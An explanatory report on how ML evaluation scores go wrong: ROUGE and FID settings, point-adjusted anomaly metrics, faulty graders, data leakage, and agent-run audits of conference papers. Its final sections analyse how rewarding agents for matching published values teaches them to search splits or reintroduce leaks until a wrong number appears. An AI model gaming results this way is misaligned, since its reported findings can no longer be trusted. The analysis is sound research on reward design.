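Researchers often score a machine-written summary with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences it shares with a summary written by a person. Packages that compute ROUGE prepare the text in different ways. Some apply stemming, which cuts words down to a common root. If the person's summary is "the model reduces errors" and the machine's is "the models reduced error", only one word in four matches without stemming, but all four match with it.

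While reimplementing earlier methods for *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about cited papers, its developers replaced one ROUGE package with another that an earlier team had used, and scores rose by about 3 points. The second package applied stemming by default and the first did not. Either setting is valid, but a paper that compares its own score from one package with a rival's score from the other may report a gain of about 3 points that comes only from the difference in settings. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a review of more than two thousand papers, found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their ROUGE scores, and that faulty packages were widely used.

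Researchers usually score image-generating models with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network converts each real and each generated image into a list of numbers called features, and the FID measures how far apart the two collections of features are. If there were only one feature, the FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower FID is better, and identical collections have an FID of 0.

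The network needs images 299 pixels wide, so the program has to shrink larger ones. A correct method blends all the original pixels that each new pixel replaces. Some widely used programs blend only a few of them, which leaves jagged edges. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank a set of face photographs once with each method and compared the results. The FID between the two sets was 4.36, although they contained the same photographs. The researchers then scored StyleGAN2, a model that generates faces.

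| Real photographs | Generated faces | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Proper shrinking | Proper shrinking | 2.98 |
| Faulty shrinking | Faulty shrinking | 2.75 |
| Proper shrinking | Faulty shrinking | 7.45 |

Recent models' scores on these photographs usually differ by less than 1, so the mismatch in the last row would hide any real difference between the models. This mismatch can easily happen when one team shares features computed from the real photographs and another uses different software to compute features for its generated images. Using the faulty method for both sets makes the model look slightly better than it should, because the ignored pixels contain some of the differences between real and generated faces.

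The image file format can also change the score. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 4.00 on church photographs stored as JPEGs, a format that discards some detail. When Parmar and colleagues saved the generated images as JPEGs too, the FID improved to 3.48 with no change to the model. They released clean-fid, a program that handles images in a standard way. An FID published before a team adopted such a standard is hard to interpret without the exact code that produced it.

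### Credit for near misses

Some scoring rules are lenient by design, but they also give high scores to models that have learned nothing. The best-documented case comes from anomaly detection, in which a program monitors a stream of readings, such as those from a water treatment plant, and raises an alarm when something is wrong. Researchers score it by precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of abnormal time steps that it flags) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are.

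For years, most papers on time-series anomaly detection applied point adjustment before scoring. If the program flags any time step within an anomaly, this rule counts every step of that anomaly as detected. This is reasonable enough, since one alarm may be all an operator needs. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a small example in which the rule raises recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same alarms.

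Long anomalies make the rule easy to satisfy by luck. Suppose a series has 10,000 time steps and two anomalies of 500 steps each, and a program flags 1% of steps at random. It will raise about 10 alarms during the anomalies and 90 at other times, for a precision of 10%, a recall of 1% and an F1 of about 0.02. But it has a 99% chance of hitting each anomaly at least once. Point adjustment will therefore usually count all 1,000 anomalous steps as correct detections, against 90 false ones, which raises precision to 92%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.96.

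Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that this happens on the field's standard benchmarks. On SWaT and WADI, two sets of readings from water systems, random anomaly scores reached an F1 of 0.969 and 0.965 with point adjustment, compared with 0.216 and 0.109 without it. On four of five benchmarks, random scores beat every published method listed in the paper. Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting an anomaly only when the program has flagged more than a set percentage of it, and comparing every new method with an untrained one.

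Other researchers proposed further replacements, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested these on six benchmarks by counting how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single random attempt, no replacement failed badly. The worst was affiliation-F1, which scores alarms by how close they are to an anomaly, and the random detector reached the 90% threshold on at most 11% of series. That share passed 25% when Lyu reported the best of three random attempts, and reached 98% with the best of 41. For measures based on AUC, it passed 25% at around ten attempts. Measures based on precision and recall stayed almost flat on nearly all the benchmarks, as did the rule that Kim and colleagues had proposed. So a metric that holds up against one random attempt can still fail when developers choose their result by test score, the practice described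 in the previous section.

Another option is to subtract what chance would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a formula from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

A random detector then gets 0 on average and a perfect one gets 1. If random scores get an F1 of 0.969, as on SWaT, a method with an F1 of 0.98 has an adjusted score of 0.011/0.031, or about 0.35. The formula makes a small lead over chance visible, but it can't recover information that the generous rule discards, such as how much of each anomaly the method found.

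### Wrong answer keys and broken graders

Tests of language models and agents need a grader, which may be a list of right answers, a program that inspects the agent's work, or another model. The grader can be wrong even when the code that adds up its verdicts is correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of these tasks the correct outcome is to leave the booking database unchanged, and the grader accepted an empty reply as if it were a justified refusal.

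Wrong answer keys usually lower the scores of good models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors, including wrong keys and unclear questions, in 57% of the virology questions examined from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If 6 of 100 keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 94%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least three of the wrong keys, which suggests that it memorised the key or learned the same mistakes from the same sources. An auditor can find wrong keys with less work by first checking the questions where several good models agree with each other but not with the key.

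### Feeding in predictions with a known score

An auditor can find many of these faults by running the scoring code on made-up predictions whose correct score is easy to work out, without having to read the code.

| Predictions | Right score | Score with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for all 14,541 candidates | 0.0007 | 1.0 if ties count as wins |
| Labels of two neighbours, drawn at random from four equal classes | 25% | 44% if either label counts |
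| Random alarms in the anomaly example | F1 of about 0.02 | About 0.96 with point adjustment |
| The real photographs, submitted as generated images | FID of 0 | 4.36 if the code shrinks the two sets differently |
| Right answers for 200 cases, wrong ones for the last 10 | 95.2% | 66.7% if batches count equally, 100% if the code drops the last one |

The check in the second row would have caught the gzip error. If the labels are random, the chance that at least one of two labels is right is 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%, well above the 25% expected from a single guess.

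Constant, random and perfect predictions are useful but miss some faults. Perfect predictions can't reveal a fault in how the code combines batches, because every batch scores 100% and so does any average of them. Random predictions may not reveal it either, since they score about the same in every batch. The last row of the table therefore uses predictions that are perfect except in one known place. Auditors can move the wrong answers to the first batch or the rarest class and check whether the score changes when it shouldn't.

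If the authors saved their model's predictions, the auditor can also recompute the score with a second program, written from the definition of the metric. This is much quicker than retraining the model, and may take only minutes for a few hundred predictions. If the second program reuses the first one's code, it will repeat any bug in it. The two programs can disagree without either being faulty, as the ROUGE packages show. When they disagree, the auditor has to find out which settings the paper describes and which ones produced the scores it reports for competing methods.

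The simplest test is to count the scored cases. The scoring program should print how many predictions it used, and that number should match the size of the test set. On ETTh2, it would have printed 2,048 instead of 2,545. Sometimes readers can check the published score without running the code. With 200 test cases, each answer changes the accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 83.7% is impossible. Either the score covers a different number of cases or it is an average over batches, classes or several runs, and the paper should explain which. This check works only for small test sets, because with 10,000 cases any score with one decimal place is possible.

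### Why published errors lean upward

Several of these bugs make a good model look bad. Batch averaging lowered a score from 77% to 60%, mismatched image shrinking raised an FID from 2.98 to 7.45, and a grader that fails to parse an answer because of an extra space will mark it wrong. Programmers presumably make these mistakes about as often as ones that inflate scores, but inflated results are more likely to be published.

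Developers are more likely to look for a bug when a score is disappointing than when it is as good as they hoped. Suppose 100 projects each have a scoring bug, which raises the score in half of them and lowers it in the other half. If the developers find 40 of the bugs that lower the score but only 10 of those that raise it, 40 of the 50 remaining bugs inflate the result. Even if developers checked every score equally carefully, they would still publish more errors in their favour, because a method with a score that is too low may seem no better than earlier work, which leads its developers to abandon it.

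The largest errors documented here made new methods look better than they were, which fits this account. These cases can't prove it, because critics tend to investigate surprisingly good results and have little reason to reanalyse mediocre ones.

When developers rerun older methods for comparison, a low score for those methods makes their own look better, so they have less reason to check whether the older methods' code is running properly. Baseline scores may therefore tend to be too low in the same papers whose main results tend to be too high. An auditor who doubts a paper's lead should also run the tests with known predictions on the code that scored the baselines.

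## Estimating how many published results are wrong, and by how much

The checks so far deal with one paper at a time. Someone who wants to train an agent on a thousand published values also needs a rough idea of how many are wrong before auditing any. Nobody seems to have measured this for machine learning as a whole. The evidence comes from reviews of single fields, experiments in which researchers make mistakes on purpose, and audits, mostly done with AI agents, of recent conference papers.

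### Reviews of single fields

The largest collection of reviews is Kapoor and Narayanan's list at Princeton University. As of May 2024, it included 41 reviews in 30 fields, which found 648 affected papers. For 20 of the reviews, the list also gives the number of papers examined. The table shows ten of those reviews.

| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers with leakage | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
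| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 (100%) | Related cases in both sets |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 (91%) | Inputs that reveal the answer, training on the future, related cases in both sets |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 (78%) | Several, including no separate test set |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 (73%) | Several, including no separate test set |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 (68%) | Choosing features on all the data |
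| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) | No separate test set, preprocessing on all the data |
| Medicine, 2012 | 71 | 27 (38%) | No separate test set |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 (26%) | No separate test set, duplicates, biased samples |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 (19%) | Training on the future |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related cases in both sets |

The 20 reviews cover 1,014 papers, and the reviewers found leakage in 560 of them, or 55%. That percentage can't be used to estimate how many such papers are wrong overall, because Kapoor and Narayanan list only reviews that found problems, which excludes any field whose papers were clean. Researchers are also more likely to review a field when they already suspect problems.

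Reviewers also count differently. Two reviews of radiology, published a year apart, put the share of affected papers at 26% and 78%. Research quality can't have changed that much in a year, so most of the gap must come from which papers the reviewers chose and what they looked for. Of the 560 papers, 156 are from law, and some of their scores may be wrong only if read as forecasts, as in the human rights example.

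Other problems make the 55% too low. A reviewer can often tell from the text that a paper had no test set, but usually needs the code to see that the authors chose features before splitting the data. Many papers come without code, and a reviewer who can't find a fault may count the paper as clean.

Leakage also doesn't always distort a score much, as the experiments on scaling showed. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that a claim affected by a failure of this kind lacks adequate evidence but may still be true. Narayanan says several of his own applied projects have had such failures. Kapoor and Narayanan's list also leaves out research on new general-purpose methods, which makes up much of what machine learning conferences publish.

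A random sample avoids the bias towards suspicious papers. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) sampled research that trains models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They audited 101 of an estimated 1,585 such experiments published between 2019 and 2023, with two people reading each paper. In 24 papers they found no test on data kept out of training, and in seven more they couldn't tell whether there was one. Given the size of the sample, the true share of papers without such a test is probably between 16% and 33%.

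This is only part of the problem in that field, because the team did not look for leaks in the papers that did have a test set. At least 42 papers balanced the classes with methods such as SMOTE, which cause leakage if applied before the split. Only 19 papers linked to their code, so in most cases outsiders could not check whether this had happened.

The audit found 427 issues, and only one paper had none. The total includes 82 papers that did not link to their code and 50 behind a paywall, but neither problem makes a score wrong. The number of issues did not fall over the five years, and it was only weakly related to a paper's citation count.

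Some audits instead check whether a paper's printed scores are consistent with each other. Suppose a paper tests a classifier on 200 scans, 20 of which show a tumour, and reports that it found 80% of the tumours, that 50% of its alarms were right and that its accuracy was 95%. The first two figures imply that the classifier found 16 tumours, missed four and raised 16 false alarms. That makes 20 errors and an accuracy of 90%, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong. Destefanis and colleagues cite two earlier audits that used such checks. One found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers on defect prediction, and the other found inconsistent scores in about 30 of 100 highly cited papers on medical images. Some of these may be typing errors, but an agent rewarded for reproducing the paper's results would still have to match the mistyped number.

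### How much each mistake adds to a score

Few of these reviews measure how far off the scores were. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Simon Roth did so by deliberately making the mistakes on 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset is a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 inputs. For each one, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly, then again with a single mistake, using the same random seed and data split. The difference between the two AUCs is the effect of the mistake. Most of the experiments used logistic regression and random forests.

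Roth sorts the mistakes into four classes. Estimation leakage means calculating a statistic, such as an average, from all the data. Selection leakage means using test results to make a choice. Memorisation leakage means training on copies of test cases or on artificial cases derived from them. Boundary leakage means splitting the data in a way that doesn't match how people would use the model.

| Class | Mistake | Average change in AUC |
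|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaling the inputs using all the data | 0.000 |
| Estimation | Several preprocessing steps in a row, each using all the data | −0.007 |
| Selection | Picking the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 |
| Selection | Replacing each category with its average outcome, test cases included | +0.021 |
| Selection | Using the test score to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
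| Memorisation | Copying test cases into the training set, at a rate of 10% | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Boundary | Splitting at random when the data change over time | +0.023 |

These results agree with the brain-scan experiments that found little harm in correcting for scanning sites before the split. Scaling inside each round of cross-validation makes no measurable difference on ordinary tables like these, though textbooks emphasize it heavily. Choosing features on all the data added only 0.001 for tables with many more rows than inputs, but added 0.018 on average for 49 datasets with many inputs for their size.

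How much a mistake changes the AUC depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Roth repeated four of the mistakes on samples of different sizes and found these average changes.

| Rows | Scaling on all the data | Best of ten models by test score | Best of ten random seeds | Extra copies of the rare class made before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 200 | +0.002 | +0.068 | +0.084 | +0.177 |
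| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not measured |

Roth estimated how much of the gain from picking the best of ten models is luck by using the gain from choosing among random seeds, which should be pure luck. Roth concluded that luck explains about 90% of the gain from picking the best model on a typical dataset. But the paper has two conflicting figures for the best of ten seeds. One experiment gives +0.045, and another gives +0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. If the figure is 0.016, luck explains only about 40% of the gain from picking the best model. The inflation on a dataset of about 1,900 rows is therefore between 0.016 and 0.036. At 10,000 rows, most of the remaining gain comes from real differences between models.

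The boundary figure is also uncertain. It comes from only 14 datasets with genuine dates, and the score rose on eight. The largest effect, +0.12 for credit card fraud, came from a sample of 20,000 rows and shrank to +0.013 when Roth used all 284,000. As a check, Roth ran the same test on 92 datasets of currency prices, where the past should not help prediction, and the average effect was close to zero.

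Roth lists 13 limitations. The experiments use only tabular data, so the results may not apply to images, text or large neural networks. The "clean" scores come from ordinary cross-validation, which can also give scores that are too high if rows from the same person or period end up on both sides of a split. In that case, the differences understate the true inflation. Roth worked alone, develops software meant to prevent these mistakes, and has not yet released the raw results. The experiments also leave out scoring bugs and inputs that reveal the answer, which can distort scores more than anything in the table.

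Even so, the averages suggest that the famous cases are unusual. In one of the civil war papers, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64 after correction, far more than Roth measured for an ordinary mistake on a medium-sized dataset. Critics tend to write up the worst errors they find. Most wrong scores are probably too high by a few hundredths, and a small minority by much more.

A gap of a few hundredths can also be due to chance, and papers tend to understate how much scores vary by chance. Researchers often report a 95% interval calculated from the spread of scores across rounds of cross-validation. Roth compared such intervals with scores on a separate half of the data, and only 55% of the intervals contained the separate score. The usual formula treats the rounds as independent, although they share most of their training data. So a score from a sound evaluation can fall outside a paper's reported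 interval even if the authors made no mistake.

### Audits of machine learning conferences

Since 2025, AI agents have made it possible to check conference papers by the hundred. The results, which often make alarming headlines, combine three very different problems: code that is missing or fails to run, code that does something other than what the paper describes, and code that runs without errors but gives a number that was never correct.

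*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, examines a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In their system, AuditOwl, an AI agent compares each paper with its code, and a separate check then tries to refute each finding. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial.

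The findings are therefore fairly reliable, but most concern incomplete code or code that differs from the paper. Only 8% of papers had code that AuditOwl could locate for every result it traced. Technical bugs and serious faults of method, which are more likely to make a score wrong, are a minority of the 609 findings. Even a serious fault may be in an experiment unrelated to the paper's main score.

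A mismatch between paper and code can still create a wrong target. For example, a paper may describe one loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise) while its code uses another. The printed score is correct for the code, but an agent that has only the paper may follow it faithfully and get a different score.

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to run the experiments. In July 2026 it published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, another of the largest conferences, out of 23,918 submissions. Its agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 papers and more than 80% for eight. Two Chinese technology outlets disagree on how many papers these counts are out of. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives the total as 105, the number of papers for which SAI completed a run. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*,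 gives it as 92, the number with at least five checkable claims. The 92 is more likely to be right because it comes with a rule for which papers count. With that total, the shares are 37% and 9%.

The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, so 程 goes too far in describing the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. Many failures also had nothing to do with whether the score was right. 机器之心 mentions missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies, as well as four papers that relied on models since taken offline. When SAI left out experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%.

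The remaining failures include real contradictions. One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but in the released version 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of reliability scores from a model acting as judge, but its code contained neither the judge nor a script that could produce the table. Neither outlet reports how many of the failures were checked by people.

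In the broadest audit, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited the public to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents over 19 days in July and August 2026. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and every claim held up in 266 (12%). At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

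The 23% is the share of papers with at least one contested claim, which is different from the share of papers that are wrong. Participants examined about 16 claims per paper on average. If each of these papers had only one contested claim, 1.4% of all claims would be contested. The true figure must be higher, but the chance that a paper's main score is wrong could still be well below 23%.

The tests were also often small. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told them to attempt an independent reproduction even when no code or data were available. It allowed toy versions of an experiment when the real one was infeasible, and similar open models in place of closed ones. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, while SAI estimates that the median cost of rerunning an ICML talk paper in full is $8,900. An automated judge checked the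 published logs. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later review showed that some falsifications were mistaken.

Some claims were falsified without any experiment. In the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge's *Falsification logbook*, a participant marked all six claims of a paper on reasoning in language models as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's tables. One claim was that scores fell by 45% as the problems became more complex, but the participant calculated a drop of 35%. If that calculation is right, the 45% figure is wrong, but nobody tested the underlying scores.

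Abid also describes errors that people confirmed, and some authors have begun correcting them. The errors include a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long. Of these, only the padding error clearly produced a score that was never correct.

When the code runs, it usually gives the published result. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an official audit of 74 figures and 59 tables. People compared every plot that the agents produced with the one in the paper, and judged all the plots from successful runs within the computing budget to be good matches. The papers' authors took part in the process, so they may be more cooperative than most. The matches show that the results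 can be reproduced, but the results could still be wrong.

Another much-quoted figure is that 99.2% of papers contain errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reached it by using GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Of these, 54% were in mathematics or formulas, and only 9.3% were in tables or figures, a category that includes wrong captions. About 27% of the papers had at least one mistake that GPT-5 rated as potentially substantive. One such mistake was describing a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million, which could mislead a reader but doesn't change any score.

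The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). All 316 came from 60 papers in which the program had flagged a potentially substantive mistake, so the share confirmed may differ for other papers. The program had access only to the papers, so it could detect that a table contradicted the text but not that a test set contained training cases. The 99.2% figure therefore gives almost no information about how many test scores are inflated.

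### Why known refutations are too few

Counting published refutations would give a far lower figure than any of these audits, mainly because few people attempt them, partly because of the cost. According to 机器之心, 17 of the 105 papers that SAI ran would each cost more than $100,000 to rerun in full, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Rerunning all 105 would cost at least $3.8 million, or about $36,000 per paper. That covers only repeating the original experiments, and checking whether their evaluations were correct also takes expert time.

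Critics also have few places to publish. *Position* (2025) calls on machine learning conferences to set up a track for refutations and critiques. It lists prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including one on data condensation and privacy that won a prize at ICML in 2022. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now an official part of NeurIPS, but it accepted only 16 papers this year, and a paper there may either confirm or refute a result (*MLRC 2026*, 2026).

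Even a well-founded complaint may not lead to a retraction. Destefanis and colleagues found that two papers in their sample were full of garbled terms, such as "novel insects" for new bugs, a common sign of text disguised to get past plagiarism checks. Other researchers had already cited both papers. Destefanis and colleagues asked the authors, editors and publishers to retract them, without success.

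Automated checks also miss many errors. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, their program caught 60% of them. Stanford University's lecture slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* give 46.7% as the best detection rate on a test with 92 real discrepancies between papers and code. An audit can also report errors that aren't there, as some of the ICML participants did. People can review these false alarms, but nobody reviews the errors that the program missed.

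### A range for the share of wrong targets

Suppose a developer collects recent conference papers with public code and data, keeps only those whose published score someone has reproduced by rerunning the code, and takes one main score from each. A score counts as wrong if a correct evaluation would change it by more than one percentage point, or 0.01 in AUC. The table combines a guess at how many papers have each kind of error with a guess at how often that error changes the score by more than this threshold.

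| Error | Papers with the error | Share of these off by more than a point | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set used to choose the result | 30–60% | 10–25% | 3–15% |
| Test data or answers reached the model in training | 10–20% | 30–50% | 3–10% |
| Fault in the scoring | 5–15% | 40–50% | 2–7.5% |

If the errors occur independently, between 8% and 29% of the targets have at least one error that matters. A pool of 1,000 would contain roughly 80 to 290 wrong targets, most of them too high.

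None of the audits measured these inputs. The first row assumes that using the test set to make choices is common, since even widely copied example code does it. It also assumes that the effect is usually small, because many conference benchmarks have 10,000 or more test cases. The second row assumes that official splits prevent many of the leaks found in the field reviews, but that benchmark questions in language models' training text add new ones. The third row has the least evidence, because almost nobody has tested the scoring code of a random sample of papers.

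The estimate is most sensitive to the first row. If choosing by test score moved the result by more than a point in half of the papers that do it, the top of the range would rise from 29% to 42%. This could easily happen among papers that use small test sets.

For papers that apply machine learning to another science, 25% to 50% is more plausible. These papers tend to have smaller datasets and often use their own splits. Four of the 12 civil war papers had errors that overturned their main finding. In defect prediction, about a quarter of the papers had no proper test, though a developer could spot and exclude most of those. The 55% from the field reviews is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes harmless leaks and comes from fields with known problems.

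These ranges are for papers picked without regard to their results. A developer who picks papers with impressive results, like those of the four faulty civil war papers, should expect a larger share of wrong targets.

Measuring the share of wrong results directly would require a large sample. If experts correctly re-evaluated the main scores of 100 random papers and found 15 wrong, the true share could be from about 9% to 24%. With 400 papers and the same proportion, the range would be about 12% to 19%. At $36,000 per paper, the computing alone for 400 papers would cost more than $14 million, though ordinary papers may be cheaper to run than those chosen for talks.

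## What a reward for matching a wrong number teaches

A developer who expects about one in ten published values to be wrong may still train an agent on all of them, because the other nine are correct. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the agent has to do to earn the reward for matching a wrong value.

Suppose a paper reports that its tumour classifier is 94% accurate, but its accuracy on new scans is only 81%. The authors merged several collections of scans without noticing that they overlap, so 70% of the test scans have a copy in the training set. The classifier has memorised these copies, so it avoids the 19% error rate it would have on new scans. This adds 0.70 × 0.19, or about 13 points, to the reported accuracy. An agent receives the paper and the scans, but no code. It earns a match reward if its own classifier's accuracy on a test set of 200 scans is within one point of 94%.

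### Three ways to work on the task

One agent corrects the evaluation. It removes the copies, gets about 81% and earns nothing, and working more carefully won't change that.

A second agent follows the paper as written. If the paper says the authors merged the collections and split them at random, the agent does the same, gets 94% and earns the reward. If the error came from something the paper leaves out, such as a bug in an unpublished script, this agent also gets 81% and earns nothing.

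A third agent changes the split, the random seed or the preprocessing until the number appears. With 200 test scans and a true accuracy of 81%, a correct evaluation reaches 93% less than once in 500,000 tries, so new seeds and splits alone won't be enough. The agent has to bring back a leak, which isn't hard because there are few common mistakes. Six yes-or-no choices, such as whether to remove copies and whether to balance the classes before the split, give only 64 combinations. At half an hour each, trying them all takes 32 hours of computing.

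When the inflation is small, the agent can match the published value without a leak. If that value were 84%, about one correct evaluation in five would come within a point of it by chance, and an agent that tried ten different splits would have about a 90% chance of at least one match. Most wrong targets are probably closer to this case than to the one with 13 points of inflation.

Searching for a run that matches the target raises the chance of reward even when the target is correct. If a paper correctly reports 81%, a single correct run on a new split of this size lands between 80% and 82% only about 35% of the time, but at least one of ten such runs almost always does.

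Some of this searching is legitimate, because papers leave out details. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt the tables of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods, without the original code. An AI review traced the largest share of the mismatches to incomplete or wrong descriptions of the code in the papers. One paper didn't specify which number stood for Democrats in its data. An agent that guessed 100 got a C for the table, and one that correctly guessed 200 got a B. Trying both and keeping the one that reproduces the table would be a sensible way to recover the missing detail. But the same method also recovers an unreported mistake, and the agent can't tell from the match which of the two it has found.

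### What each approach earns

The table compares the three approaches on a pool in which 10% of the targets are wrong. The success rates are invented for illustration.

| Way of working | Success on right targets | Success on wrong targets | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the evaluation | 60% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Follow the paper as written | 60% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Search until the number appears | 65% | 50% | 0.635 |

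Searching earns 0.095 more than correcting. Wrong targets contribute 0.05 of this (10% × 50%), and right targets that are hard to match contribute 0.045 (90% × 5%). Removing every wrong target would still leave an advantage of 0.05, about half. If 29% of targets were wrong, the top of the range estimated for conference papers in the previous section, the advantage would be 0.18.

The result holds even if the time spent searching makes an agent match fewer of the right targets. The searching agent would still earn at least as much as the correcting agent unless its success rate on those targets fell below about 54%.

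The comparison changes when the agent has the released code. Suppose that rerunning this code gives the published value 95% of the time, whether or not that value is right. An agent that only reruns the code earns 0.95 on average, without searching. An agent that uses the same code but fixes the errors it finds earns 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The gap is again 0.095, but now all of it comes from wrong targets. Training on such tasks gives an agent little practice at adjusting its work to hit a given number, but it does make the agent less likely to correct an evaluation. It may also make the agent less likely to inspect one, since inspection takes time and can only lead to a lower reward.

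### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at the 94% target evaluate correctly and fail, and one leaves the copies in and succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the leaky attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. If the target were correct and five of eight attempts matched it, each success would get an advantage of only 0.77. A rare success on a wrong target can therefore change the model more than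 three times as much as an ordinary success on a correct one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this process to natural selection and work out where it leads when the rewards contain errors. They sort attempts into good and bad and define J as the chance that a good attempt is rewarded minus the chance that a bad one is. Bad attempts take over if J is negative but die out if it is positive, in which case errors in the reward only slow their decline. They tested this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

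If "good" means correcting the evaluation and "bad" means searching for the number, J in the example is 0.54 − 0.635, or −0.095. The theory deals with one task at a time, so it doesn't strictly apply to an average over many papers. But J is negative for both kinds of target, −0.05 for right ones and −0.5 for wrong ones.

Hiding the published value from the agent makes a large difference because the agent can no longer search for the number. A fixed habit of evaluating badly would also usually lower its reward, because its results would overshoot the right targets. Suppose an agent always leaves copies in, and matches 50% of the wrong targets but only the 20% of right targets where copies happen not to matter. It would earn 0.23, far less than the 0.54 for evaluating correctly.

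The protection is weaker in fields where most published values are wrong. An agent trained on preterm birth research, for example, might get more reward by adding synthetic cases before splitting the data than after. An agent could also learn which signs, such as a tiny dataset or a vague description of the split, suggest a particular mistake. The published number can also be hard to hide from the agent, since papers often repeat their main result in the abstract, the discussion and several tables.

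### Whether wrong targets act like random noise

Some research seemed to support the hope that wrong targets average out in training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a language model on maths problems whose answer keys were supposed to be entirely wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a standard test was within 5% of what it reached with correct keys.

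Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases the checking program rejected a correct answer because it was in a different format. They removed 16% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong, and repeated the training. Accuracy was 9% lower than with correct answers, and the model did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. When random numbers replaced the answers, the model ended up worse than before training.

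They also tested the effect of ordinary human errors, which are more like the mistakes in published papers. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

This seems to conflict with Rad and colleagues' finding that, when J is positive, errors in the reward only slow learning. But in their model each reward has some chance of being flipped, so a bad program may pass once and fail the next time, and good programs still do better over many attempts. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time and never the right one, so J is negative for that problem, however high it is on average. A wrong published value does the same, so the more pessimistic results are the better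 guide.

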